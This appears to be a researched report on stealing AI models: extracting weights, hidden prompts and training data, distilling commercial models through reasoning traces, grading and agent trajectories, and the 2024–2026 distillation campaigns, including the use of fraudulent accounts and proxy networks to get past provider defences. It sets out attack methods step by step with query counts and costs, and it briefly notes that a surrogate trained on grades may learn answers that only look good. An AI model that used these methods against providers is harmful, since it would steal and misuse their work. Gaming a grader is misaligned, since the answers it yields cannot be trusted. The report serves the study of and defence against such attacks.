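Recovering training data is a different attack, in which someone gets a model to repeat texts it learned from. Carlini, in *privacy copyright and generative models*, describes checking 1,800 possible examples from OpenAI's early model GPT-2 by hand and confirming that the model had memorised 600 of them. Anyone who obtains those texts learns something about the training data, and perhaps about the people mentioned in it, but does not get a copy of GPT-2.

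However, extraction can make it easier to recover training data. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) studied a model that recognised the faces of 40 people. An earlier method needed about 20,600 queries to reconstruct one recognisable face, or around 800,000 for all 40. Tramèr and colleagues extracted a close copy of the model with 41,216 queries, then reconstructed every face from the copy without querying the original again.

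An attacker might also want the hidden system prompt, the instructions a company gives a model before each conversation. Someone who discovers the prompt of a travel company's booking assistant can imitate the assistant by renting the same model and giving it the same instructions. The prompt doesn't reveal the model's weights. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) mentions a method that reconstructs hidden prompts from the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens. These probabilities also help an attacker recover parameters, so a provider that hides the probabilities makes both attacks harder.

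### Better students and accidental copies

Task accuracy extraction includes copies that outperform the victim, the model being copied. Tramèr and colleagues note that a copy can predict the true answers better than the victim while matching the victim's answers poorly. A copy that outperforms the victim may also have learned from other material, or started with abilities that the victim lacked.

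A better test of extraction is to compare the copy with the model its maker could have trained without the victim model's answers. Jagielski and colleagues made this comparison with an image classifier trained on a billion Instagram pictures. The victim chose the right label out of 1,000 for 84.2% of pictures in a standard test. A copy trained on the victim's labels for about 130,000 pictures scored 64.5%, and a model trained in the same way on the data set's own labels scored 62.5%. Using the victim's labels therefore improved accuracy by two percentage points.

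The same comparison works when a student outperforms its teacher. Suppose a teacher scores 80% and its student 85%. If the student would have scored 70% after the same training without the teacher's answers, those answers contributed 15 points. Outsiders can rarely make this comparison, because they don't know what else went into the student's training.

A model can also learn from another model's answers by accident. People post chatbot answers on websites, and a developer who collects billions of web pages for training will collect some of those answers. The developer hasn't queried the other model or chosen any of the questions, so this isn't extraction, even if the new model's answers come to resemble the other model's in some ways.

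The case is less clear if someone publishes a large collection of a model's answers and a developer downloads it. It seems reasonable to call this extraction if the collector queried the model so that others could train copies on the answers. The provider could find the queries in its records, but under the collector's account, not the developer's. Similar behaviour in two models is therefore weak evidence that one model's developer extracted it from the other.

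### Solving for the weights of a simple model

Parameter recovery is easiest for logistic regression, a simple model that estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. It multiplies each of *d* facts about the borrower by a weight, adds a constant, and converts the total into a probability *p*. Anyone who sees the probability can reverse the conversion:

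log(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b

Here *x* is the list of facts, *w* is the list of weights, *w·x* is the sum of each fact times its weight, and *b* is the constant. The attacker chooses *x* and receives *p*, so each answer gives one linear equation. The attacker can find the *d* + 1 unknown numbers from *d* + 1 answers, provided that each query adds information that the others don't.

Suppose a lender's model uses two facts, income and debt, with weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of 0.5. An attacker who knows none of these numbers asks about three invented borrowers:

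1. For (0, 0), the model answers 0.622. The left side of the equation is 0.5, so *b* = 0.5.
2. For (1, 0), the model answers 0.924. The left side is 2.5, so the weight for income is 2.5 − 0.5 = 2.
3. For (0, 1), the model answers 0.378. The left side is −0.5, so the weight for debt is −0.5 − 0.5 = −1.

The attacker can compute all three numbers correctly to two decimal places from answers rounded to three, and exactly from unrounded answers. If the attacker had asked about (2, 0) instead of (0, 1), the answer would have revealed nothing about the weight for debt.

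Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average, and never more than 113, to recover logistic regression models trained on a range of public data sets. At Google's minimum price at the time, $0.50 per 1,000 queries, copying any one of these models would have cost less than ten cents. The number of queries depends only on how many input features the model uses, so training a model on more data doesn't make it more expensive to copy.

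They also tested commercial services, attacking models they had trained in their own accounts. On Amazon's service, 650 queries and 70 seconds were enough to copy a model that recognised handwritten digits. The copy matched the original on every input they tested.

Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions, have no equation to solve. Tramèr and colleagues used the model's confidence scores to recognise which path an input had taken through the tree, then varied one input value at a time to see when the path changed. Copying two trees on the BigML service took 1,150 and 4,013 queries.

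A provider can make these attacks more expensive by returning only the final answer, without a probability. Attacks then needed up to 100 times as many queries, but for many types of model the copies still matched the original on more than 99% of possible inputs. At the prices of the time, copying a logistic regression model with 100 times as many queries would still have cost only a few dollars.

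### Finding the kinks in a small neural network

A neural network computes weighted sums in layers, with a simple non-linear step between layers. In many networks this step is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. If every unit works this way, the network's output is piecewise linear, meaning that it changes at a constant rate as the input changes, except at kinks where a unit switches on or off.

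The kinks reveal the weights. Take a network with one such unit and two inputs:

f(x₁, x₂) = 3 × max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ − 1)

While the unit is off, small changes to the inputs do not change the output. Once it switches on, the output rises by 6 for each unit of x₁ and falls by 3 for each unit of x₂. The attacker can measure both rates and conclude that the weights inside the unit are in the ratio 2 to −1. The position of the kink, where the unit switches on, then gives the constant. Nobody can tell from the answers whether the weights are 2 and −1 with a multiplier of 3 or 1 and −0.5 with a multiplier of 6, but the two versions behave identically.

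In a larger network, many units affect the output at once. But usually only one unit switches at each kink, so the attacker can isolate it by subtracting the rates of change on one side from those on the other. The method that Jagielski and colleagues developed has four steps:

1. Move through the possible inputs in a straight line and find the kinks. If two points lie on either side of a single kink, extending the straight segment at each point shows where they meet.
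2. At each kink, measure how the rates of change differ, which gives the unit's weights up to a common multiplier.
3. Send a few more queries to find out on which side of the kink the unit is on.
4. Solve ordinary linear equations for the weights of the final layer.

The researchers tested this on networks with one hidden layer that classified small images. Copies of networks with up to 50,000 parameters gave the same answer as the original on all 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. At 100,000 parameters, the copy gave a different answer on two of them. A version of the method that used some training to repair errors reached 99.3% agreement on a network with 400,000 parameters. Every image the researchers altered to fool copies made with this version also fooled the original.

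The attack took about 12 queries per parameter, or 150,000 queries in total for the smallest network and 4.8 million for the largest. At that rate, extracting a model with seven billion parameters would take about 84 billion queries.

The method does not work on language models. It needs raw output scores at very high precision and inputs that the attacker can change by tiny amounts, but a language model's input consists of whole tokens, which cannot be changed by tiny amounts. In networks with more layers, the attacker also has to work out which layer each kink belongs to, and small errors in one layer grow in the next. Other researchers later extended the approach to deeper ReLU networks. But Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) explain in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that none of these methods works on commercial language models, which are also far larger and contain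 components that the methods cannot handle.

### One layer of a commercial language model

Carlini and colleagues started from the model's last layer instead. Just before a language model chooses a token, it represents the text so far as a list of *h* numbers, where *h* is the model's hidden width. The last layer multiplies this list by a table of weights to produce one score for each token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden width. For example, Meta's open model LLaMA 7B has a hidden width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

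The scores therefore cannot vary freely. Imagine a model with a hidden width of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens. Three different questions produce these scores:

- question A: (1, 0, 1, 2)
- question B: (0, 1, 1, −1)
- question C: (3, 2, 5, 4)

The scores for C equal three times those for A plus twice those for B. The scores for any later question will also be some combination of A and B, so the attacker can conclude that the hidden width is 2. In general, if *W* is the last layer and the columns of *H* are the hidden lists for a series of questions, the scores form a table

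Q = W × H

The rank of *Q* is the number of its linearly independent columns. It cannot exceed the hidden width, and it almost always equals that width once the attacker has sent enough queries.

Real scores contain rounding errors, so the attacker looks for a sharp drop in the size of the independent components rather than a drop to exactly zero. Carlini and colleagues tested this on six open models whose widths they knew. Their estimate was within one of the true width for five models. For GPT-2 Small it was 757 instead of 768, because that model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

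Commercial services returned log probabilities for only the most likely tokens, typically the top five, but let customers add a "logit bias" to the score of any token to make it more or less likely. An attacker could use these two features together to recover the other scores. If an unlikely token receives a boost of 30 and then appears 18 points above the model's own first choice, its score without the boost must be 12 points below. Each query could compare four tokens with the first choice, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens took 25,000 queries for each question. Finding the width alone took fewer, because the attacker needed scores for only slightly more tokens than the width.

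With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues attacked five of its models:

| Model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

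OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish those of the GPT-3.5 models. The researchers recovered the last layers of ada and babbage almost perfectly, apart from an unavoidable ambiguity. To keep the other models' weights secure, they only estimated what recovering those layers would cost. In a blog post also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, they wrote that most people, themselves included, had dismissed such attacks as impractical.

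The ambiguity resembles the one in smaller networks. In the example with four tokens, the attacker knows that every set of scores is a combination of A and B, but every set is also a combination of A and C, and the attacker can't tell from the answers which pair the model stores in its last layer. If the model used different hidden numbers and its last layer compensated for the change, every answer would stay the same. Carlini and colleagues prove that no attacker can fully resolve this ambiguity from the scores. They suggest that the rounded form in which companies store large models might in principle help an attacker, because only one version of the layer would fit the rounding, but finding it could be extremely hard.

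The last layer is also a small part of a model, with about 2% of the weights in LLaMA 7B (roughly 131 million) and about 0.4% in the 65-billion-parameter version. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to the layer before it.

Finlayson and colleagues discovered the same weakness independently. They collected nearly 6,000 sets of scores from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that its width was at most 4,600 to 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, since developers usually choose powers of two and faulty outputs make the width look larger. For the guess to be right, roughly 500 of their outputs must have been faulty, so it is plausible but uncertain.

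They also inferred that the model probably used about seven billion parameters for each token, like most known models of that width. This inference is weaker still, because models with the same width can have different numbers of layers. The total number of parameters could also be much higher, because some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token.

Finlayson and colleagues think this information helps customers more than it harms providers. A model's possible scores act as a signature that changes when the provider retrains the model. A customer could use the signature to detect an unannounced update, or to show that a company is selling an open model as its own.

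### How the providers responded

OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues warned them. OpenAI stopped logit bias from affecting the log probabilities its API returned. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Logit_bias does not work now*, a user dated the change to 3 March and complained that it had broken a program that tracked the probabilities of particular tokens. In another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, a user reported that as of March 2024 the service could list the top 20 tokens instead of the top five.

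The change made the attack more expensive but still possible. An attacker who sees no probabilities can still boost an unlikely token until the model outputs it instead of the most likely one. The smallest boost that works equals the gap between the two tokens' scores. Carlini and colleagues put the cost at about ten times that of the original attack. They also calculated that any method of this kind would need at least about half as many queries as their best one.

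Removing the logit bias would stop every version of the attack that Carlini and colleagues describe, but customers also use the bias for legitimate purposes, such as keeping a model from writing certain words. The researchers suggest replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, which would allow this use and still prevent the attack. In December 2026, OpenAI's help pages still listed a logit bias from −100 to 100 for some models, so the slower attack may remain possible on those.

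A provider can also mislead an attacker about a model's width. Carlini and colleagues appended random numbers to GPT-2 Small's hidden list and added extra weights small enough to have little effect on its answers. This made the model's width appear to be 1,024 instead of 768. An attacker therefore can't be sure that a measured width is real unless the provider confirms it.

### How far attackers can infer parameters

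The attack in Brundage and colleagues' 2018 scenario was already possible against simple models when they published it. Two years earlier, Tramèr and colleagues had demonstrated it on their own models, hosted on commercial services. They inferred the parameters from inputs and outputs alone by solving equations, which required no new AI ability.

The 2024 attacks on large language models recovered the models' width and, for two of OpenAI's older models, one layer with some ambiguity. This breached confidentiality, because OpenAI had not published these numbers, but it gives a competitor very little. Finlayson and colleagues point out that knowing the width doesn't help a rival improve its own model. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the layer, and did not expect to steal an entire commercial model bit for bit.

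A competitor can also train a model on the victim's answers, which is easier than computing its parameters. Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, trained a model with seven billion parameters on 10,000 answers from one with 14 billion, so the two could not have had the same weights. Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, describe this kind of copying, not parameter recovery, as the growing threat to commercial models.

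## Copying abilities by training on a model's answers

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies often distill their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. An attacker can use the same method, with the victim model as the teacher and the surrogate as the student. Distillation that the provider forbids is called adversarial distillation, but the training works the same way.

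### From questions to a surrogate

The experiment by Jiang shows the procedure on a small scale:

1. Choose questions. Jiang used 3,000 mathematics problems, 3,000 programming tasks and 4,000 open-ended requests, such as writing a summary or a story.
2. Collect answers. The teacher answered each question once.
3. Train the student to predict the answers, one token at a time. Jiang's student was an open model that could already follow instructions, and it went through the whole collection three times.
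4. Test the student on new questions. Jiang used 500 mathematics problems, 164 programming problems and 80 conversations. Without new questions, the test could not distinguish ability from memory.

The questions asked largely determine what the student model learns. The US security policy think tank CNAS (2026) points out that a developer can target specific skills by choosing what to ask and how often.

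### Matching probabilities and matching text

Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce a number called the loss, which measures how far its predictions are from the target. The best-known version comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. It requires the teacher's score *z* for every possible answer, and converts the scores into probabilities:

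pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The temperature *T* controls how evenly the probabilities are spread. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a teacher completes "The capital of Australia is" with Canberra 90% of the time, Sydney 9% and Melbourne 1%. At a temperature of 2, these probabilities become about 70%, 22% and 7%, so the less likely answers have more influence on the student.

The student's own probabilities, *q*, come from its scores in the same way. The loss is a weighted average of two parts:

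L = −α T² Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ − (1 − α) log q(correct answer)

The first part is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The second part, which uses a temperature of 1, gets smaller as the student gives the true answer a higher probability. The weight α sets the balance between them. Raising the temperature weakens the first part's effect on training by roughly a factor of T², so multiplying that part by T² compensates.

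A customer of a commercial language model usually sees only text, or at most the probabilities of a few likely tokens. The surrogate then has to learn from the tokens the victim model actually wrote:

L = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here *x* is the question and *yₜ* is the token at position *t* of the answer. If the victim wrote "Canberra" and the surrogate gave that token a probability of 50%, the loss for that token is 0.69. Training that raises the probability to 80% reduces the loss to 0.22.

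The text shows which token the victim model chose, but not how likely the alternatives were. For example, it doesn't show that the model gave Sydney nine times the probability of Melbourne. According to *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015), the relative sizes of even very small probabilities contain significant knowledge.

An attacker who sees only text can recover some of the information in a model's probabilities by asking the same question many times. If the service picks tokens at random according to those probabilities, the text-only loss averaged over many answers equals the loss for matching the probabilities directly. But a token with a probability of 1% appears only about once in every hundred answers, so learning from text takes many more queries than learning from the probabilities.

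### Reasoning traces

Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from an industry group of leading AI developers, describes several ways to get more than final answers from a victim model. One of the most urgent is collecting reasoning traces, the text a model writes while it works out an answer.

If the answer to a mathematics problem is 42, a surrogate trained on the answer alone has one or two tokens to learn from and no working. A 2,000-token trace of the victim model's working provides 2,000 tokens to learn from. Each one is also easier to predict, because the surrogate only has to get from one line of working to the next. If the victim model tries a method, finds a mistake and starts again, the surrogate can learn to do that too.

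Jiang found that students trained on answers that included the working solved 67.8% of the mathematics problems, while students trained on bare answers solved 31.4%. In programming, where the student scored 91.5% with the working included, removing it had no such effect, probably because a finished program already shows how to solve the problem. Part of the drop in mathematics may reflect harm to an ability the student already had, since training on bare answers can teach a capable student to stop writing out its working.

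Longer traces are not always better. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) notes that a detailed derivation may contain the right reasoning in a form the student struggles to learn. In *TraceForge* (2026), traces in a form familiar to the student raised scores by 3.7 and 7.1 points over the teacher's own traces, with the same questions and answers.

### The victim model as a grader

An attacker can also have the surrogate answer the questions and ask the victim model to grade its answers. The grades then serve as rewards for training the surrogate with reinforcement learning. Suppose the surrogate answers a question four times and gets grades of 2, 4, 6 and 8. A common method subtracts the average, 5, from each grade and adjusts the probability of each answer in proportion to the result. This makes the answers graded 6 and 8 more likely and the other two less likely, with the largest changes for the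 answers graded 2 and 8.

Grades help because they apply to the surrogate's own mistakes. The victim model's answers may never show how to recover from an error that the victim doesn't make. Grading also works for tasks without an answer key, such as writing an essay, and doesn't require the surrogate to copy the victim's wording. The surrogate may even learn to write better answers than the victim would, because judging an answer is often easier than producing one. But the attacker risks training the surrogate to write whatever earns high grades, including answers that only look good.

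The Frontier Model Forum adds that an attacker can ask the victim model to explain a grade, which reveals its criteria and how it finds errors. Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI's terms have explicitly forbidden using its models to grade or rank training material for a competing model.

### Demonstrations of tool use

An AI agent may search for a document, read it, run a program and fix the program if it fails. The complete record of such a task is called a trajectory. It shows which search the agent tried first and what it did after an error, which the final answer doesn't. *REVEAL* (2026) describes trajectories from the strongest models as a record of how they "reason, act, and respond to feedback".

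*AgentTune* (2026) used a teacher with nine billion parameters to train much smaller students to answer legal questions. The best students were trained on the teacher's complete trajectories, but the loss excluded the documents the teacher had retrieved, so the students learned to reproduce its decisions and not the documents' text. They outperformed students trained on answers alone in both tests. A student with half a billion parameters answered 45.8% of questions about contracts correctly on its first attempt, 4.8 percentage points more than when it was also trained to reproduce the documents.

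*Agentic-DPO* (2026) treats a trajectory as a series of decisions. A student model with two billion parameters scored 57.1% on a test of tool use after imitating expert trajectories. It scored 90.9% when training compared the expert's action at each step with a plausible wrong action the student might have taken. An attacker can therefore gain much more ability from the same trajectories by using a better training method.

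*Persistent Teacher Anchoring for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes training a student model to imitate a teacher's tool use as a common first step before reinforcement learning, in which the student practises on tasks of its own.

### From imitated style to transferred ability

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found that open models trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its style and became better at following instructions, but improved much less in factual accuracy, programming and problem solving. Human raters had trouble noticing these weaknesses because the copies sounded like ChatGPT. The researchers concluded that a company could protect its lead by training a powerful base model, which is the model before it is taught to hold conversations or follow instructions.

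In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek got much better results with its own reasoning model, R1. The company trained Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters on about 800,000 samples. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), about 600,000 of them were reasoning samples, and the rest covered tasks such as writing and role-playing.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a 2024 US mathematics competition, while OpenAI's o1-mini scored 63.6%. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone scored 47%. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) notes that the two largest students also beat o1-mini on programming tasks.

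DeepSeek's results show that distillation can transfer real problem-solving ability, at least where answers are easy to check. They don't refute the 2023 finding, because the setups differed too much. DeepSeek used stronger base models, filtered the samples, and trained the students on reasoning traces instead of chat answers. It also owned the teacher and could see every trace.

Distillation also doesn't always beat reinforcement learning. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) trained a range of small models on the same mathematics questions by each method, and reinforcement learning did better in almost every case. The teacher they usually used had 14 billion parameters and was far weaker than R1, which may partly explain why their result differs from DeepSeek's.

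The best models in these experiments were trained first by distillation and then by reinforcement learning. Distillation increased the number of problems a student could solve at least occasionally, and reinforcement learning then made it solve them more reliably. If a student that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts tries a problem 16 times, there is a 1.6% chance that at least one attempt will earn a reward, so it has almost nothing to learn from. If distillation raises its success rate to one in 20, the chance rises to 56%.

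### Exact traces against summaries

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google show customers summaries of their models' reasoning instead of the full traces. *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, describes an experiment on how much this protects OpenAI's models.

According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), the teacher, a model of the same class as GPT-6 Astra, worked on programming and defensive security tasks. OpenAI trained one copy of a student model on summaries of the teacher's reasoning and another on the full traces, then gave both a small amount of reinforcement learning. ExploitBench, one of the two tests, measures how far a model can exploit known weaknesses in software such as browsers. The token figures below are OpenAI's weighted counts of how much the student could write.

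| Test | Reinforcement learning | Token limit | Summaries | Full traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | before | about 520,000 | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | before | about 520,000 | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| ExploitBench | after | about 520,000 | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | after | about 520,000 | 30.6% | 38.4% |
| ExploitBench | after | about 16,000 | 18.0% | 13.6% |

The student trained on full traces did better on both tests when the token budget for reasoning was large, but the student trained on summaries did better on ExploitBench when the budget was small. A student that has learned to reason at length may run out of tokens before it finishes, though the scores alone don't establish this.

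Reinforcement learning narrowed the gap on SEC-bench Pro from 11.8 to 7.8 percentage points but widened it on ExploitBench from 6.4 to 9.8. OpenAI concluded that protecting traces limits how much ability an attacker can copy, though it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. It plans to test more student models and training methods.

Javaheri and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained a three-billion-parameter student model on approximate traces, rebuilt from the summaries and answers that customers can see. At first the student learned less from these than from full traces, but the difference almost disappeared after reinforcement learning. The result held for an open teacher model and two commercial ones, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini.

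The two experiments differ in ways that could account for this. OpenAI's student learned directly from the summaries rather than from traces rebuilt from them, and had only light reinforcement learning afterwards. Javaheri and colleagues tested only mathematics, where missing steps may be easier to fill in than in a long security task. Hiding traces probably makes copying harder, but OpenAI's experiment is weak evidence of how much it would hinder an attacker who rebuilds the traces and trains the surrogate for longer.

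### What a copy might cost

Jiang writes that a few thousand queries, costing tens of dollars, can be enough to copy some of a model's abilities. A more ambitious attacker might collect as many samples as DeepSeek used. The following estimate rests on assumed round figures:

- The attacker collects 800,000 exchanges, each with 500 input tokens and 8,000 output tokens.
- The provider charges $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens.
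- The surrogate has 32 billion parameters and goes through the collection twice.
- Training takes six operations per parameter per token, a standard approximation.
- A processor performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $3 an hour.
- Training a frontier model from scratch takes 10²⁶ operations.

The input costs $2,000 and the output $160,000. Training the surrogate takes about 2.6 × 10²¹ operations, or 1,800 processor-hours, which adds about $5,400 and brings the total to roughly $167,000. Training the frontier model takes 69 million processor-hours, which costs about $208 million at the same hourly price, more than 1,200 times the surrogate's total.

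The attacker spends almost all of the money on answers, so the estimate depends heavily on their price and length. At $1.50 per million output tokens, the price assumed in the earlier examples, the output would cost $9,600. If the attacker must discard three of every four exchanges because the answers are wrong or useless, the total at the original price rises to about $653,000, still only about 0.3% of the cost of the frontier model.

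Grading can cost even less. If the victim model reads a million attempts of 2,000 tokens each and writes 100 tokens about each one, this costs $12,500. A grader that reasons at length before giving a score would cost more.

The comparison overstates the attacker's advantage in several ways. A surrogate with 32 billion parameters would not match a frontier model on every task, so the two sums pay for models of different ability. The attacker also starts from a base model that someone else paid to train. Training one of that size on 18 trillion tokens would cost about $7 million on the same assumptions, though an attacker can download an open one for free. The estimate leaves out staff, failed experiments, the accounts needed to send so many queries, and any later reinforcement learning. It also assumes that the attacker can read the model's reasoning. Providers generally charge for hidden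 reasoning tokens too, so an attacker who sees only summaries may pay for text they never receive.

### Limits on what a student can learn

Experiments in 2023 found that a surrogate needs a capable base model. This limit has weakened because developers now give away much stronger base models, but it still applies to small students. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) cites evidence that small models can struggle to learn from the traces of stronger reasoners, and that the strongest model is not always the best teacher. An attacker may therefore build a more capable surrogate by changing the form of the traces or choosing a larger student.

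Students also learn most about the subjects the attacker asks about. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) trained American open models on a Chinese model's answers to financial questions. By their measure, the teacher's censorship was 45 percentage points higher on questions sensitive to the Chinese government than on similar questions about other subjects. The students improved at financial reasoning but became no more censored. All three researchers work for CTGT, which sells AI to financial firms and released one of the models, so the result also serves its business.

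In their experiment, a student trained on its own answers scored as well as one taught by the more advanced Chinese model, so the second student's improvement was not evidence that the stronger teacher had passed on any ability. *The distillation panic*, an article in the Interconnects newsletter, points out that a developer may use another model's outputs in only one of many training stages, which makes their contribution hard to isolate.

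OpenAI's experiment suggests that reasoning traces can improve a student model in subjects the traces don't cover. The teacher model's traces came from programming and defensive security tasks, but they also helped the student on a test of exploiting software. Those subjects are closely related, so the experiment doesn't show that traces from one field would improve a surrogate in every other field.

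A surrogate can also inherit the victim model's mistakes, because the text-only loss rewards it for predicting whatever the victim wrote. When answers are easy to check, attackers can avoid many of these mistakes by discarding the wrong answers before training. *Gym-Anything* (2026) ran the model Kimi K2.5 on 10,000 computer tasks, with up to four attempts at each, and kept only the roughly 2,000 trajectories that succeeded. Reinforcement learning with an answer key can then correct some of the remaining errors. Neither method works well for answers that can't be checked reliably, such as medical explanations or historical claims, so the surrogate is likely to repeat the victim's mistakes in those areas.

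## Campaigns to copy commercial models, 2024 to 2026

Early in 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each accused others of training on their models' answers at scale. David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, had already raised this suspicion in January 2025, the month DeepSeek released R1, according to Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*. US agencies later dated the earliest campaigns to late 2024.

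### Three reports in February 2026

Google reported that a single campaign had sent more than 100,000 requests to Gemini in an attempt to clone it, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. Google blamed companies and researchers looking for a competitive edge. It named none of them, according to Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft*. Later cases involved many more requests, but Jiang's experiment improved a student model's abilities with a tenth as many answers as the Gemini campaign requested.

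In a memo to US lawmakers on 12 February, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on the abilities of American models, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). OpenAI said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had used disguised methods to get around its defences. According to Just Security, OpenAI also said the employees had written code to access American models. Only OpenAI can check this evidence about who used the models. DeepSeek does not appear to have replied publicly.

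Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave much more detail. The company had counted over 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed them to three Chinese companies:

| Company | Exchanges | Abilities targeted | Basis for naming the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading answers, steering away from censored topics | request metadata that led to particular researchers |
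| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | tool use, programming, data analysis, operating a computer, vision | request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | programming by agents, tool use | request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its product plans |

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It said the three companies had bought access from proxy services, which resell it through large networks of accounts. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the requests used for copying with requests from unrelated customers.

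Anthropic said it had high confidence in all three attributions and that other companies had seen some of the same actors on their own platforms. It described its evidence but did not publish the underlying records. Metadata that identifies a company's researchers is good evidence that they sent the requests, but not of what they did with the answers. An AI developer may query a rival's model only to compare it with its own. A test with 500 tasks of 100 steps each takes 50,000 exchanges, so three such tests would take as many exchanges as DeepSeek's total.

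DeepSeek's requests are harder to explain as testing. Its prompts had Claude write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer and grade answers against a list of criteria, and both tasks produce training material. The case against MiniMax is stronger still, because Anthropic observed that campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. DeepSeek and MiniMax do not appear to have answered these accusations, though a Moonshot employee responded to a later one.

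### Alibaba and the dispute over Kimi K3

On 10 June, Anthropic wrote to two US senators about what it considered the largest campaign so far. According to a report of the letter carried by Euronext, Anthropic counted more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic blamed operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI laboratory, Qwen. The campaign targeted software engineering and agentic reasoning, which an agent uses to carry out tasks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

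In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of copying Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most powerful model at the time, to build Kimi K3. Moonshot had just released K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Chow (2026) noted in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable 5's answers were used to build K3.

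Randy Xian, who works at Moonshot, replied sarcastically that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in just 15 days, since Fable 5 had become public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, also quotes AI experts who called the accusation "political" and "reckless". Some pointed out that a model's output is not protected by copyright, but that affects only whether copying is theft, not whether Moonshot copied the model.

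Xian's reply is less decisive than it sounds, partly because some people had access to Fable 5 at least 33 days before K3 came out. This follows from eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, which mentions that Fable 5 was restricted two days after Anthropic's letter of 10 June.

The reply also assumes that Moonshot would have had to train the whole model on Fable 5's answers, but a developer can add such answers at the end of training, which takes far less time. Under the assumptions in the earlier cost estimate, training a model of K3's size on two passes through 800,000 long answers would take about 2.3 × 10²³ operations. A thousand processors could do that in just under a week, or less if K3 uses only some of its parameters for each token. Copying from Fable 5 was therefore possible in the time available, but that is not evidence that it happened.

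Moonshot's own description of K3 also doesn't establish whether the model was copied. CyberScoop quotes Moonshot as acknowledging on its website that K3 still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. A copy would probably trail the original, but so would a model that a slightly less advanced competitor built without copying.

### The joint advisory of September 2026

In September, the US National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). Until then, the accusations had mostly come from the affected companies and individual officials. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and wrote that the Chinese government was probably aware of their activities. They said the six companies had together extracted billions of tokens from versions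 of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

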